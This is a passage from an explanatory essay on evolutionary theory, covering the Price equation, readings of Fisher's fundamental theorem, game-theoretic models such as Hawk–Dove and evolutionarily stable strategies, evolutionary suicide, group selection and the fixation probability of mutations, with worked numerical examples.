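The covariance is the selection term. It gives the change that would occur if offspring had exactly their parents' values, as in the asexual model. The remaining term, where E means an average over all parents, is the transmission term. It covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, including recombination, mutation and a change in diet.

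Suppose half the parents are 160 cm tall and half are 180 cm, and the tall ones have three times as many children. If children grew to their parents' height, the average would rise from 170 to 175 cm, so the selection term is +5 cm. If poor food makes all children 3 cm shorter than their parents, the transmission term is −3 cm and the average rises by 2 cm.

The character can also be fitness itself. In generation 0 of the matching example, all parents are equally fit, so the selection term is zero. Their offspring are on average 0.125 less fit, so mean fitness falls by that amount. In generation 1, the selection term is +0.054 and the transmission term is −0.089, and mean fitness falls by 0.036.

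When the character is fitness, the selection term is the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, as in the asexual model, so this term can only raise mean fitness or leave it unchanged. But the Price equation is an identity that holds for any two populations linked as parents and offspring. It does not determine the size of the transmission term, so it does not imply that mean fitness will rise.

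### Fisher's theorem and its two readings

According to Fisher's fundamental theorem, the rate of increase in fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. The matching example, Moran's result and the cycles all contradict the obvious reading of the theorem, which is that the population's mean fitness increases at this rate and so can never fall.

George Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 proposed that Fisher had meant the theorem to cover only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes directly by changing allele frequencies. On their reading, the rest counts as the effect of a change in the environment, which is outside the theorem. For asexual types, this partial change is the part that Baez attributes to changes in the types' shares of the population, with growth rates held constant. For sexual populations, the calculation holds the average effects of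 the alleles constant instead.

In the heterozygote example, when *A* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, each copy of *A* that replaces a copy of *a* adds the difference between their effects, which is 0.3. The frequency changes by 0.1, and every organism has two copies, so the partial change is 2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.06. This equals the additive genetic variance divided by the mean, as the theorem states. The total change is only 0.05 because the effects themselves also change. As *A* becomes more common, a larger share of its copies are in *AA* organisms instead of heterozygotes, and its average effect drops from 0.15 to 0.08.

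On the Price–Ewens reading, this drop counts as a deterioration of the environment, even though the weather and food supply have not changed. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "environment", but it makes some sense from the standpoint of a single allele, because the other alleles in the population are part of the surroundings in which it has to succeed.

In the matching example the stretch is much greater. Every allele has the same average fitness in every generation, so all average effects and the additive genetic variance are zero. Fisher's theorem therefore correctly gives a partial change of zero, and the entire fall from 1 to 0.82 counts as part of the environmental change. On this reading the theorem holds without exception, but nobody could predict the fall from the theorem alone.

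### Whether the partial change matters

Ewens did much to establish that the narrower theorem is true, but he doubted that it was important. Baez quotes him as saying that it "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed". Baez considers the meaning of the partial change much less clear than that of the total change.

Frank (2015), in *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations*, disagrees, and notes that Price also saw little value in the split. Frank defends it by comparing it with mechanics. When a car accelerates, the seat pushes the passenger forward, yet the passenger stays still relative to the car. Physicists describe this as a balance between the direct force of the seat and an inertial force that comes from the changing frame of reference. They can study the seat's push by itself even though the passenger doesn't move inside the car.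 Frank argues that Fisher likewise wanted to isolate the force of selection and was not trying to predict how populations change.

The biologist Alan Grafen has also defended the partial change, arguing that it isolates what natural selection contributes to adaptation. For example, a population of birds may evolve better wings while its mean fitness stays constant because its predators improve too. Explaining the wings requires knowing what selection did, which the unchanged mean doesn't show.

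The comparison with mechanics supports separating a force from its net result and treating a cancelled force as real, but it does not determine how to make the separation. In generation 1 of the matching example, the selection term of the Price equation is +0.054 if one tracks whole genotypes, since *AB* and *ab* leave more offspring than the mixed types. Fisher's partial change for the same generation is zero, since no allele does better than its alternative. Both numbers describe the effect of selection, but they differ because the first holds the fitness of genotypes constant and the second holds the average effects of alleles constant.

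Fisher's choice is well justified in sexual species, because parents pass on alleles rather than whole genotypes. Recombination undoes the gain of 0.054 before the next generation begins. The partial change is the relevant quantity for explaining which alleles accumulated, but it is of little use for deciding whether a population moves towards higher mean fitness, because that depends on the total change.

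Frank also states the split with fitness measured relative to the current average. The mean of this relative fitness cannot change, so the gain and the loss always cancel exactly. The cancellation therefore can't be evidence about whether selection improves organisms.

### Sexual reproduction as a game between genes

Some computer scientists have looked for a different objective, one that belongs to the genes rather than the population. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) compare a sexual population to a repeated game. Each locus is a player, its alleles are the possible moves, and an allele's frequency is the probability that the locus plays it. All players receive the same payoff, which is the fitness of the genotype their moves produce.

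The strategy they attribute to each locus is the multiplicative weights update algorithm, which programmers use for repeated decisions, such as which of several forecasters to trust. After every round, the algorithm multiplies each option's weight by a factor that grows with the option's payoff, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021), in *Making the most of potential*, point out that when the algorithm responds as strongly as possible to payoffs, the update becomes the familiar rule of multiplying each allele's share by its relative fitness.

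The comparison applies under weak selection, when all fitnesses are close to 1. It also assumes that the loci are uncorrelated, so the share of *AB* organisms is the frequency of *A* times the frequency of *B*. An earlier version, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012), relies on the geneticist Thomas Nagylaki's theorem that recombination soon makes the correlations between loci very small if selection is weak.

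Under these conditions an allele spreads if it does well on average with the alleles it is paired with, a quality they call mixability. Suppose *AB* has fitness 1.10, *ab* has 1.05, and the mixed genotypes have 0.90. If *A* and *B* each have frequency 0.2, a copy of *A* is paired with *b* four times out of five, and its average fitness is 0.94. A copy of *a* averages 1.02. Alleles *a* and *b* therefore spread, and the population ends up as *ab*, although *AB* is fitter and was present from the start. An asexual population with the same genotypes would end up as *AB*.

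Chastain and colleagues also derive a quantity that each gene optimizes: its expected fitness summed over all generations so far, plus the entropy of its alleles, a measure of their diversity. Meir and Parkes accept the mathematics but think that readers could easily overinterpret it. The algorithm guarantees only low regret, which means that no locus would have done much better by keeping to one allele throughout. They put the shortfall in average fitness at no more than *s*² + ln(*n*)/*T*, where *s* is the largest difference of any fitness from 1, *n* is the number of alleles at the locus, and *T* is the number of generations.

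In the example, a population made up only of *ab* has no regret. Switching one locus to *A* while the other keeps *b* would lower fitness from 1.05 to 0.90. Both loci would have to switch at once to reach 1.10, and regret does not count joint changes. Meir and Parkes conclude that the outcome can be as bad as the worst local maximum, and that any population that settles at a local maximum will have low regret anyway. In their simulations with random fitnesses for eight alleles at one locus and five at another, most populations did not reach the best genotype.

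Their other objection is that even if the loci are uncorrelated in one generation, selection usually makes them correlated in the next, because good combinations of alleles leave more offspring. Nagylaki's theorem also requires selection to be weak relative to the rate of recombination, a condition that, according to Meir and Parkes, Chastain and colleagues do not discuss. Meir and Parkes repair the result by accounting for the correlations at each locus. Allele frequencies then follow the algorithm from one generation to the next for any fitnesses and any rate of recombination, but the repaired result does not guarantee that mean fitness rises.

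### When a sexual population does climb

Edhan and Hellman prove a stronger result from stronger assumptions. They also treat loci as players with a common payoff, but their model runs in continuous time, with fixed fitnesses, free recombination and loci that stay uncorrelated. They remark that Chastain and colleagues did not show that the population converges or that its mean fitness keeps rising. In Edhan and Hellman's model, mean fitness keeps rising as the population converges on a single genotype that no change at one locus could improve.

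Without correlations between loci, allele frequencies alone determine mean fitness, and the slope of mean fitness in the direction of an allele is that allele's average fitness. Alleles with above-average fitness spread, which increases mean fitness, and the population takes the steepest path if Shahshahani's distance is used at each locus. Mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in average fitness among the alleles at each locus, summed over all loci. This is the additive genetic variance of a haploid population, so the obvious reading of Fisher's theorem is correct in this model.

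Populations that start exactly on a ridge between two peaks are exceptions. In the matching example, a population with all four alleles at a frequency of 0.5 and no correlation between the loci has a mean fitness of 0.75, and it stays there because all alleles do equally well. The smallest imbalance sends it towards *AB* or *ab*. The model also covers only haploids, so it leaves out heterozygote advantage, which can keep two alleles in the population indefinitely.

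The fall from 1 to 0.875 does not contradict the theorem, because the starting population violates the assumption about correlations. Half of it is *AB* and half is *ab*, so an organism with *A* always has *B* as well. If the alleles had the same frequencies but were uncorrelated, each of the four genotypes would make up a quarter of the population, and mean fitness would be 0.75. In Edhan and Hellman's model the population would start at this lower value. The model leaves out the fall because it assumes that recombination has already removed the correlation.

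The assumption can affect where a population ends up as well as how it gets there. For example, a few *AB* organisms with a fitness of 3 might appear in a population of *ab* with a fitness of 1, where *Ab* and *aB* have a fitness of 0.5. In the model without correlation, allele *A* almost always meets *b*, so it has an average fitness of about 0.5 and disappears. In the equations that Meir and Parkes use, free recombination breaks up only half of the rare *AB* combinations. The share of *AB* therefore multiplies by about 3 × ½, or 1.5, in each generation, and *AB* spreads. It would not spread if its fitness were below 2.

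A new allele can also allow a sexual population to leave a local fitness peak. Edhan and Hellman give an example in which *a*₁*b*₁ has a fitness of 1, *a*₂*b*₂ has 2, and the mixed combinations have very low fitness. In a population that is nearly all *a*₁*b*₁, a mutation produces *b*₃, which gives a fitness of 1.5 with *a*₁ and 1.75 with *a*₂. Allele *b*₃ spreads first. Once it is common, *a*₂ does better than *a*₁ and spreads too. Once *a*₂ is common, *b*₂ does better than *b*₃ and replaces it, which brings the population to the higher peak. In an asexual population, *a*₁*b*₃ would take over and raise mean fitness to about 1.5, and the population would stay there until another useful mutation occurred.

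This route depends on *a*₂ and *b*₂ staying in the population at low frequency during the long period when they are harmful. In Edhan and Hellman's model no allele disappears, an assumption they call unrealistic. In a finite population both might well be gone by the time *b*₃ arrives.

### Additive variance and growth in wild populations

Researchers can estimate the additive genetic variance in fitness in a real population, even though they don't know the fitness of every genotype. They need to have followed the population long enough to know how the animals are related and how many offspring each one left. Relatives share alleles, so if the relatives of successful animals also tend to be successful, and close relatives more so than distant ones, part of the variation in fitness is probably additive. Relatives often share a territory or a good year as well, so the statistical model has to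 separate these influences from the genes. Bonnet and colleagues (2022) estimated the additive variance in fitness for wild vertebrates.

Such estimates usually refer to relative fitness, so an additive variance of 0.1 would mean that selection, taken alone, raises mean fitness by about 10 per cent per generation. If a population started at replacement level and gained 10 per cent in mean fitness every generation, then after ten generations its mean fitness would be about 2.6 and it would be about 73 times its original size.

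Wild populations do not grow like this for long, and the estimate does not imply that they should. It measures Fisher's partial change, and the rest can be just as large in the other direction. If a habitat supports 1,000 breeding birds, mean fitness has to stay close to 1 over the long run, however much the birds improve. Each generation faces better competitors than its parents did, along with evolving parasites, varying winters, and new harmful mutations.

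A population can therefore adapt rapidly while its numbers stay flat. To detect the adaptation, one would have to place birds from the original population among their descendants ten generations later and see whether the original birds left fewer offspring. Selection may also be keeping the numbers flat. If a warming climate lowers mean fitness by 10 per cent per generation and selection raises it by about as much, the population holds its numbers. Without additive variance, its mean fitness would fall by nearly two thirds in ten generations.

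## When selection favours what lowers the population's fitness

A type spreads if it leaves more offspring than the average member of the population. It may do so by finding more food or surviving the winter better, but also by taking food from others or killing them. In the models with fixed fitnesses, one type's success never changed another's fitness, and mean fitness fell only when sexual inheritance broke up good combinations of alleles. When organisms affect one another, selection can lower mean fitness by itself.

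Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common the types around it are. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a precise test. Selection is frequency-independent if, for any two types, the difference between their growth rates is the same in every environment that a population could create. The earlier crowding example, with growth rates of 3 − *N* and 4 − *N*, passes this test because crowding slows both types equally.

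### The Hawk–Dove game

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory into the study of animal behaviour. They treated fitness as the payoff in a game where the value of a move depends on what the other player does.

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it and risk injury. Doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. The teaching page *Hawks & Doves* uses *V* for the value of the resource and *C* for the cost of an escalated fight.

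Suppose the prize adds 2 offspring and an injury subtracts 4. When two hawks fight, each wins half the time and is injured half the time, so its average payoff is (2 − 4)/2, or −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each. These payoffs are added to the offspring an animal would have had anyway, so a negative payoff means fewer offspring than without the contest.

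If animals meet at random and hawks make up a share *p* of the population, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 3*p* and a dove's is 1 − *p*.

| Share of hawks | Payoff to a hawk | Payoff to a dove | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Hawks do better than doves while they are in the minority and worse once they are in the majority, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves, with a mean payoff of 0.5. An all-dove population would have a mean payoff of 1, but the first hawk to appear in it would get a payoff of 2, and its descendants would spread.

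When a hawk takes the prize from a dove, the mean payoff doesn't change, because the prize is worth 2 offspring whoever gets it. Only fights between hawks lower the mean. They make up *p*² of all contests, and each reduces the total by 4 offspring, or 2 per animal, so the mean payoff is 1 − 2*p*². Selection depends on the difference between the payoffs of hawks and doves, and a prize taken from a dove widens that difference just as much as one gained without loss to any other animal.

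This population does better when fights are more dangerous. If an injury reduces payoff by 20, hawks settle at 10 per cent of the population and the mean payoff is 0.9. If it reduces payoff by only 2.5, hawks settle at 80 per cent and the mean is 0.2.

### Shading trees and toxic bacteria

Selection can also completely replace a productive population with a less productive one. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes an example from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick's textbook *Evolution*. In a population of bushes that bear a lot of fruit, some plants evolve a trunk and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken, which leaves more water and nutrients for the plants with trunks. A trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, but this matters little while there are bushes to shade. Once every plant is a tree, the trees shade one another and bear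 less fruit than the bushes did.

As an invented example, suppose that among bushes a bush leaves 10 seedlings and a tree leaves 12, while among trees a bush leaves 4 and a tree leaves 7. Trees do better in both settings, so they take over, and the average falls from 10 to 7. If each plant's seedling count changes linearly with the share *p* of trees around it, the average is 10 − 4*p* + *p*², which falls throughout as *p* rises from 0 to 1. Both types leave fewer seedlings as trees spread, and this loss outweighs the gain from trees replacing bushes.

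The same essay describes a cycle in bacteria, also from the textbook. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Making both takes energy, but a toxin maker among sensitive bacteria kills its competitors. Once only toxin makers are left, the toxin has no competitors to kill, and a mutant that makes only the antidote grows faster. After such mutants have replaced the toxin makers, the antidote is useless too, and sensitive bacteria, which make neither, spread. A new toxin maker can then kill them.

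Suppose that a population grows at a rate of 1.00 when its bacteria are sensitive, 0.95 when they are resistant and 0.90 when they make toxin. Over one cycle, toxin makers replace the sensitive bacteria, resistant bacteria replace the toxin makers, and sensitive bacteria replace the resistant ones. The growth rate falls from 1.00 to 0.90, then rises to 0.95 and back to 1.00. Each type outcompetes the one it replaces, yet after three replacements the population is back where it started.

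Kerr, Riley and colleagues tested this in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (2002) with three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*: one that makes a toxin, one that resists it and one that is sensitive to it. They grew the strains together in shaken flasks and on plates. When they moved the bacteria to fresh plates, they either preserved the pattern of patches or scrambled it.

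Where the pattern stayed intact, all three strains survived. Toxin makers advanced into sensitive patches, resistant cells into patches of toxin makers, and sensitive cells into resistant patches. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, toxin makers wiped out the sensitive strain, and then the resistant strain outgrew the toxin makers until only it remained. The strains were related as in the textbook cycle, but in a well-mixed population the cycle stopped after two steps because no sensitive cells were left to displace the resistant ones. Over longer periods, mutation or migration could reintroduce sensitive cells.

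### Invasion fitness and evolutionarily stable strategies

When fitness depends on the other organisms present, a type has no single fitness value. *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) therefore treats fitness as a function of the type and its environment. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival, its reproduction or its effect on its surroundings, including the rest of the population.

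Invasion fitness is the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment that the existing population, the residents, has created. Because the mutant is rare, it barely affects that environment. The residents' invasion fitness is zero, since over the long run their numbers neither grow without limit nor fall to nothing. A mutant with negative invasion fitness dies out, while one with positive invasion fitness can spread, although chance may remove it while it has few copies.

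An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. For games between two players, Van Cleve gives the original conditions. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the fitness of an individual that plays *x* against *y*. Strategy *x*\* is an ESS if, for every alternative *y*, either

*w*(*x*\*, *x*\*) > *w*(*y*, *x*\*)

or the two sides are equal and *w*(*x*\*, *y*) > *w*(*y*, *y*). The extra condition settles ties. A mutant that does exactly as well as the residents when it meets them must do worse than they do in its occasional meetings with other mutants.

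In the Hawk–Dove game, the ESS is to play hawk half the time. Every strategy gets 0.5 against it, so its stability depends on the tie-breaking condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability *h*, the ESS gets 1.5 − 2*h*, and the mutant gets 1 − 2*h*² against itself. The difference is 2(*h* − ½)², which is positive for every mutant. For example, the ESS gets 1.5 against a pure dove, while another dove gets only 1.

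An ESS is thus a best reply to itself, meaning that no other strategy does better in the environment it creates. A population of doves would have twice the mean payoff of a population at the ESS, but the definition does not compare whole populations, and the two never compete in this model. Hawks and doves compete within one population, where both face the same mixture of opponents.

A population can also settle below its maximum mean fitness when its members only help one another. Bratus and colleagues analyse a hypercycle, a ring of types in which each type grows in proportion to how common the previous one is. With three types and rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, selection brings the population to shares of about 33, 28 and 39 per cent, where mean fitness is 0.098. Mean fitness is highest, at 0.101, when the shares are 27, 38 and 35 per cent. Selection would move a population away from that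 maximum because the types differ in fitness there.

Evolution may not reach an ESS even when one exists. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that some strategies resist every invader, yet populations that start with other strategies do not evolve towards them, so they prefer to read the first S as "steady" rather than "stable". Sexual inheritance can also keep a population from reaching an ESS, if no combination of the available alleles produces the strategy. Van Cleve reviews work by Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others showing that this obstacle matters less over long periods. New alleles keep disturbing any equilibrium that falls short of the ESS, and the equilibria that resist all new alleles are those whose average behaviour is an ESS.

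### When evolution maximizes something fixed

The failure of mean fitness as an objective leaves open whether evolution maximizes something else. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, found the exact condition. If ρ(*X*, *E*) is the fitness of strategy *X* in environment *E*, there must be a score ψ for strategies and a score φ for environments such that

sign ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign [ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*)]

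Each strategy has one number, each environment has one number, and their sum determines whether the strategy grows or declines. The environment may have any number of features, but they may affect growth only through its one number, which must combine them in the same way for every strategy.

Showing that this is enough is easy. A resident population with strategy *X* settles where its own growth rate is zero, so the score of its environment is −ψ(*X*). A mutant with strategy *Y* can then invade exactly when ψ(*Y*) − ψ(*X*) is positive, meaning that its score is higher than the residents'. Each successful invasion therefore raises the score. Proving that no other kind of model has this property is harder.

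The crowding example meets the condition when each type's score is its growth rate in an empty habitat. Selection maximizes this score, but it also raises *N* from 3 to 4, which makes the environment worse for every individual.

This deterioration occurs whenever selection maximizes a score for strategies, because it then also minimizes the matching score for environments. Gyllenberg and colleagues call this the pessimization principle. In these cases, evolution ends with the worst environment in which any available type can survive, and with the type that can only just survive in it.

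The quantity that selection maximizes may be hard to guess. Gyllenberg and colleagues discuss a population that multiplies by *a* per generation when uncrowded, and by *a* / (1 + *E*)^*b* under a crowding pressure of *E*. Selection maximizes ln(*a*)/*b*, so a type that reproduces faster under good conditions can still lose. Suppose one type has *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, and another has *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. Their values of ln(*a*)/*b* are 1.15 and 1.61. The first type reproduces twice as fast in an empty habitat, but it stops growing at a pressure of 2.16, where the second still multiplies by 1.58 per generation. Once the second has taken over, the pressure rises to 4, and the first multiplies by only 0.4.

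A score can also rise while the population's output falls. In the example of trees and bushes, trees can invade a population of bushes, but not the reverse. Evolution therefore maximizes any score that is higher for trees, while lowering the number of seedlings per plant.

Many models have no such score. In the Hawk–Dove game, hawks can invade doves and doves can invade hawks, so each would need a higher score than the other. In the toxin cycle, toxin makers would have to score higher than sensitive cells, resistant cells higher than toxin makers, and sensitive cells higher than resistant ones, which is also impossible. Gyllenberg and colleagues note that a single such cycle proves that no optimization principle exists.

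A function that peaks at the ESS always exists, since anyone can find the ESS and then draw a curve that is highest there. Gyllenberg and colleagues exclude such functions as uninformative by requiring that maximizing the function predict the outcome under any restriction on the available strategies. A curve drawn after finding the ESS would fail if, for example, a physical limit put that ESS out of reach.

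The theorem concerns models, so it is uncertain how often real populations meet the condition. Gyllenberg and colleagues regard optimization principles as exceptions, and attribute their frequent appearance in textbooks to simplifications that make the mathematics easier. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise conclude from more recent literature that evolution rarely optimizes, in either populations or whole ecosystems.

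Yet biologists who predict traits by maximizing fitness often get good results. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain this by pointing out that an ESS does maximize invasion fitness in the environment that arises when the population follows it. A biologist who measures the present environment and calculates the best strategy for it may well find that the animals already follow that strategy. But the calculation takes the environment as given, even though the population partly creates it. The calculation therefore helps little in predicting what will evolve under a new fishing regime or a warmer climate, where the population and its environment change together.

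### Selfish genes inside one body

An allele can also spread even though it harms the organism that carries it. Normally, an organism with two different alleles at a locus passes each to half of its offspring. Some alleles, known as meiotic drivers, reach more than half, for example by disabling the sperm that do not contain them.

Suppose a driver reaches 90 per cent of a carrier's offspring, and carriers have a fitness of 0.8, compared with 1 for non-carriers. In a sexual population of constant size, organisms have two offspring on average, because each offspring has two parents. When the driver is rare, a carrier therefore has an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 offspring, and 90 per cent of them inherit the driver. Each copy of the driver leaves 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 copies in the next generation, an increase of 44 per cent. Under fair inheritance, an allele with the same effect on its carriers would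 decline by 20 per cent per generation.

The outcome depends on the fitness of organisms that inherit two copies. If it is also 0.8, a driver that starts at 1 per cent of all copies exceeds 98 per cent within 16 generations, and mean fitness falls from nearly 1 to 0.8. If these organisms die before reproducing, their deaths halt the driver's spread at 73 per cent, but by then mean fitness has fallen to 0.38.

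House mice carry drivers of roughly the second kind, called *t* haplotypes. Males with one copy pass it to most of their offspring, and many embryos with two copies die. But the figures above do not apply to mice, because *t* haplotypes bias inheritance only in males.

Genes elsewhere in the genome can limit the damage. A gene on another chromosome shares the carrier's loss of fitness but gets none of the driver's extra transmission. If a mutation in such a gene restores fair inheritance, its carriers' offspring inherit the driver less often, and selection tends to favour the mutation. Selection can therefore increase the fitness of one gene, the driver, while reducing that of the organism and most of its other genes.

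### Evolution towards extinction

Selection can lower a population's fitness until nothing is left, which theorists call evolutionary suicide. Parvinen and Dieckmann give an example with consumers that harvest a living resource. A consumer grows in number at the rate

*e* *s* *N* − *m* − *k* *C*

where *s* is how intensively it harvests, *N* is the average amount of resource, *e* is its efficiency at turning food into offspring, *m* is its basic death rate, and *k* *C* is the extra mortality from competition with *C* other consumers. (Parvinen and Dieckmann use a different symbol for *k*.) Whatever the values of *N* and *C*, a mutant that harvests more intensively grows faster than the residents, so harvesting always increases.

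The resource reproduces poorly when it is sparse. As harvesting intensifies, the population approaches a threshold beyond which the resource cannot replace its losses at any density, and both species collapse. Although harvesting evolves gradually, the extinction must be sudden, according to a theorem that Parvinen and Dieckmann cite. If the consumers declined smoothly to zero, they would hardly affect the environment just before extinction, and a mutant that cannot survive in a nearly empty environment could not invade it.

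Parvinen and Dieckmann show that selection can drive a population extinct even when it maximizes some quantity. If *k* is zero, the only feature of the environment that matters to consumers is *N*, so the condition of Metz and colleagues holds, and selection maximizes *s*. In the numerical example for this case, the resource settles at a density of 1 without consumers and dies out if it starts below 0.125. As harvesting intensifies, the consumer and resource populations begin to cycle. The swings grow until one of them takes the resource below the level from which it can recover, and the consumers starve to extinction while *s* is still rising.

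Shared goods can produce the same outcome. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes soil microbes that release enzymes to break down organic matter, which feeds every cell nearby. In a single well-mixed site, a cell that spends less on enzymes always grows faster than its neighbours, because it gets the same food. Enzyme production declines until the population starves. In a finite population, starvation is less certain, because chance sometimes eliminates the cells that spend less or lets mutants that spend more take over.

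*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in a wide range of ecological models, but few empirical studies have examined it. One of the exceptions it names is an experiment on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that survives starvation by cooperating.

When food runs out, tens of thousands of *Myxococcus* cells gather into a mound. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, only a small minority become spores, which can survive until food returns, and many of the others die. Some mutants make few spores on their own but a disproportionate share when mixed with normal cells. These mutants exploit signals that they do not produce properly themselves.

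Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed several of these cheaters with normal cells and took the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation, spore germination and growth. Some cheaters persisted with little effect on the population as a whole, and some persisted after the population crashed. Others became so common that too few normal cells remained to support them. Then either the cheaters died out and the normal cells recovered, or the entire population died out.

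The experiment shows that selection within a population can destroy it in the laboratory, under a starvation regime that gave cheaters repeated opportunities, but not how often this happens in soil. *The Limits of Our Explanation* reports that in some later experiments, cooperators that had lived with cheaters for a long time evolved a way to suppress them. Populations can also collapse without defective cells. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) paired nine strains from distant places that each made spores well alone. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In a majority of the mixtures, the harm was mutual and reduced the total number of spores, sometimes to zero.

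For larger organisms, biologists have to rely on comparisons between species. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that selection may favour in individuals although they raise the species' risk of extinction. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments, because species with these traits also differ from their relatives in other ways.

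### Selection among groups

Some biologists reply that populations with harmful traits will lose out to other populations. If groups of cooperators grow larger or survive longer, they can send out more founders, and selection among groups may then outweigh selection within them.

For example, suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. Cooperators help everyone in their group but leave fewer offspring than its selfish members. If *x* is the share of cooperators in a group, a selfish member leaves 1 + 2*x* offspring and a cooperator leaves 0.4 fewer.

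| | Offspring of cooperators | Offspring of selfish members | Share of cooperators before | Share of cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative group | 176 | 52 | 80% | 77% |
| Selfish group | 20 | 112 | 20% | 15% |
| Both together | 196 | 164 | 50% | 54% |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises overall, because the more cooperative group produces 228 offspring and the more selfish one 132. This gain depends entirely on the difference between the groups. If both had started with 50 cooperators, the cooperators' overall share would have dropped to 44 per cent. The gain lasts only if the offspring form new groups that again differ from one another. If the two groups stay apart, selfish members eventually take over both.

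Michael Wade (1976), in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, tried this with flour beetles. He kept many small, separate populations in containers of flour and counted the adults at regular intervals. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a third, he founded each new population from a single existing one and let every population leave one successor, so selection could act only among the beetles within each population.

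Flour beetle populations without selection among groups became much smaller during the experiment. Selection within groups was reducing the number of beetles, probably because flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, which feeds the cannibal but leaves fewer adults in the container. Selection among groups was strong enough to counter this effect. Populations chosen for high numbers quickly came to have far more adults than those chosen for low numbers.

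Selection among groups favours whatever property leads a group to found other groups. In his treatment for low numbers, Wade made that property a small population. In nature, large groups may often send out the most founders, but a group that spreads by driving out its neighbours could succeed just as well while harming the species as a whole.

Wade also supplied conditions that wild populations often lack. He founded each new population with a few beetles, so chance made the populations genetically different, and no beetles moved between containers to even out the differences. He replaced the less successful populations at every round, which made selection among groups strong and fast. Where animals move freely between groups, or where groups last for many generations before they split or die out, selfish types can spread everywhere. In the *Myxococcus* experiments, a population that died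 out left an empty flask, but in soil, nearby cooperators might settle the empty spot if cheaters had not reached them first.

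## How mutation and chance limit the search

Selection can only spread types that a population already contains. New alleles come from mutation, and each one begins as a single copy in one organism. Mutation corresponds to the random flips in the machine with three switches. It produces changes, and selection and chance together determine which of them last.

### What mutation proposes

The simplest mutation replaces one letter of DNA with another. One such mutation can turn a gene of 1,000 letters into any of 3,000 other sequences, out of more than 10^600 possible sequences of the same length. A population therefore tries out only sequences very close to those it already has.

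Many mutations make no difference. Drossel explains that cells read DNA three letters at a time and that 64 triplets code for only 20 amino acids, so changing the third letter often leaves the protein the same. Inserting or deleting a letter does more damage because it shifts how every later triplet is read. The vast majority of copying errors are harmful, and very few are useful.

Mutation can also make larger changes. Segments of DNA move from one place in the genome to another, whole genes duplicate, and bacteria take up genes from other species. Some sites mutate more often than others, but mutation is not directed at what the organism needs. For example, an antibiotic makes a resistance mutation valuable, but it does not make that mutation more likely than a useless one.

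### The chance that a new mutant takes over

A useful mutation can disappear before selection has had much effect on it. In the Wright–Fisher model, which gives the probability of such a loss, *N* haploid organisms produce exactly *N* offspring and then die. Each offspring's parent is drawn at random, with a probability proportional to the parent's fitness. A mutant with a 1 per cent advantage has 1.01 offspring on average, but a 36 per cent chance of having none. If it has one or two, each of them runs much the same risk of leaving no offspring. Good and bad luck average out only when there are many copies of the mutation.

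A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. For a single new mutant with an advantage of *s*, the probability of fixation is approximately

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

For a harmful mutation, *s* is negative. In a large population the denominator is close to 1 for any useful mutation, so the probability is about 2*s*. With a 1 per cent advantage it is 0.0198, so about 98 per cent of these mutations are lost. Even with a 10 per cent advantage, 82 per cent are lost. Drossel shows that the probability is *s* instead of 2*s* if organisms die and are replaced one at a time, so the exact figure depends on how the population reproduces.

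A neutral mutant has a 1/*N* chance of reaching fixation. After enough time, the whole population descends from one of the *N* organisms alive today, and without fitness differences each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

| Population size | 1% advantage | Neutral | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.0000009 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | effectively 0 |

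Selection has little influence on fitness differences much smaller than 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the population size, because random variation in the number of offspring outweighs them. That limit is 1 per cent for a population of 50 and one part in two million for a population of a million. In a population of 50, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent is more than half as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, but in a population of 500 it almost never does.

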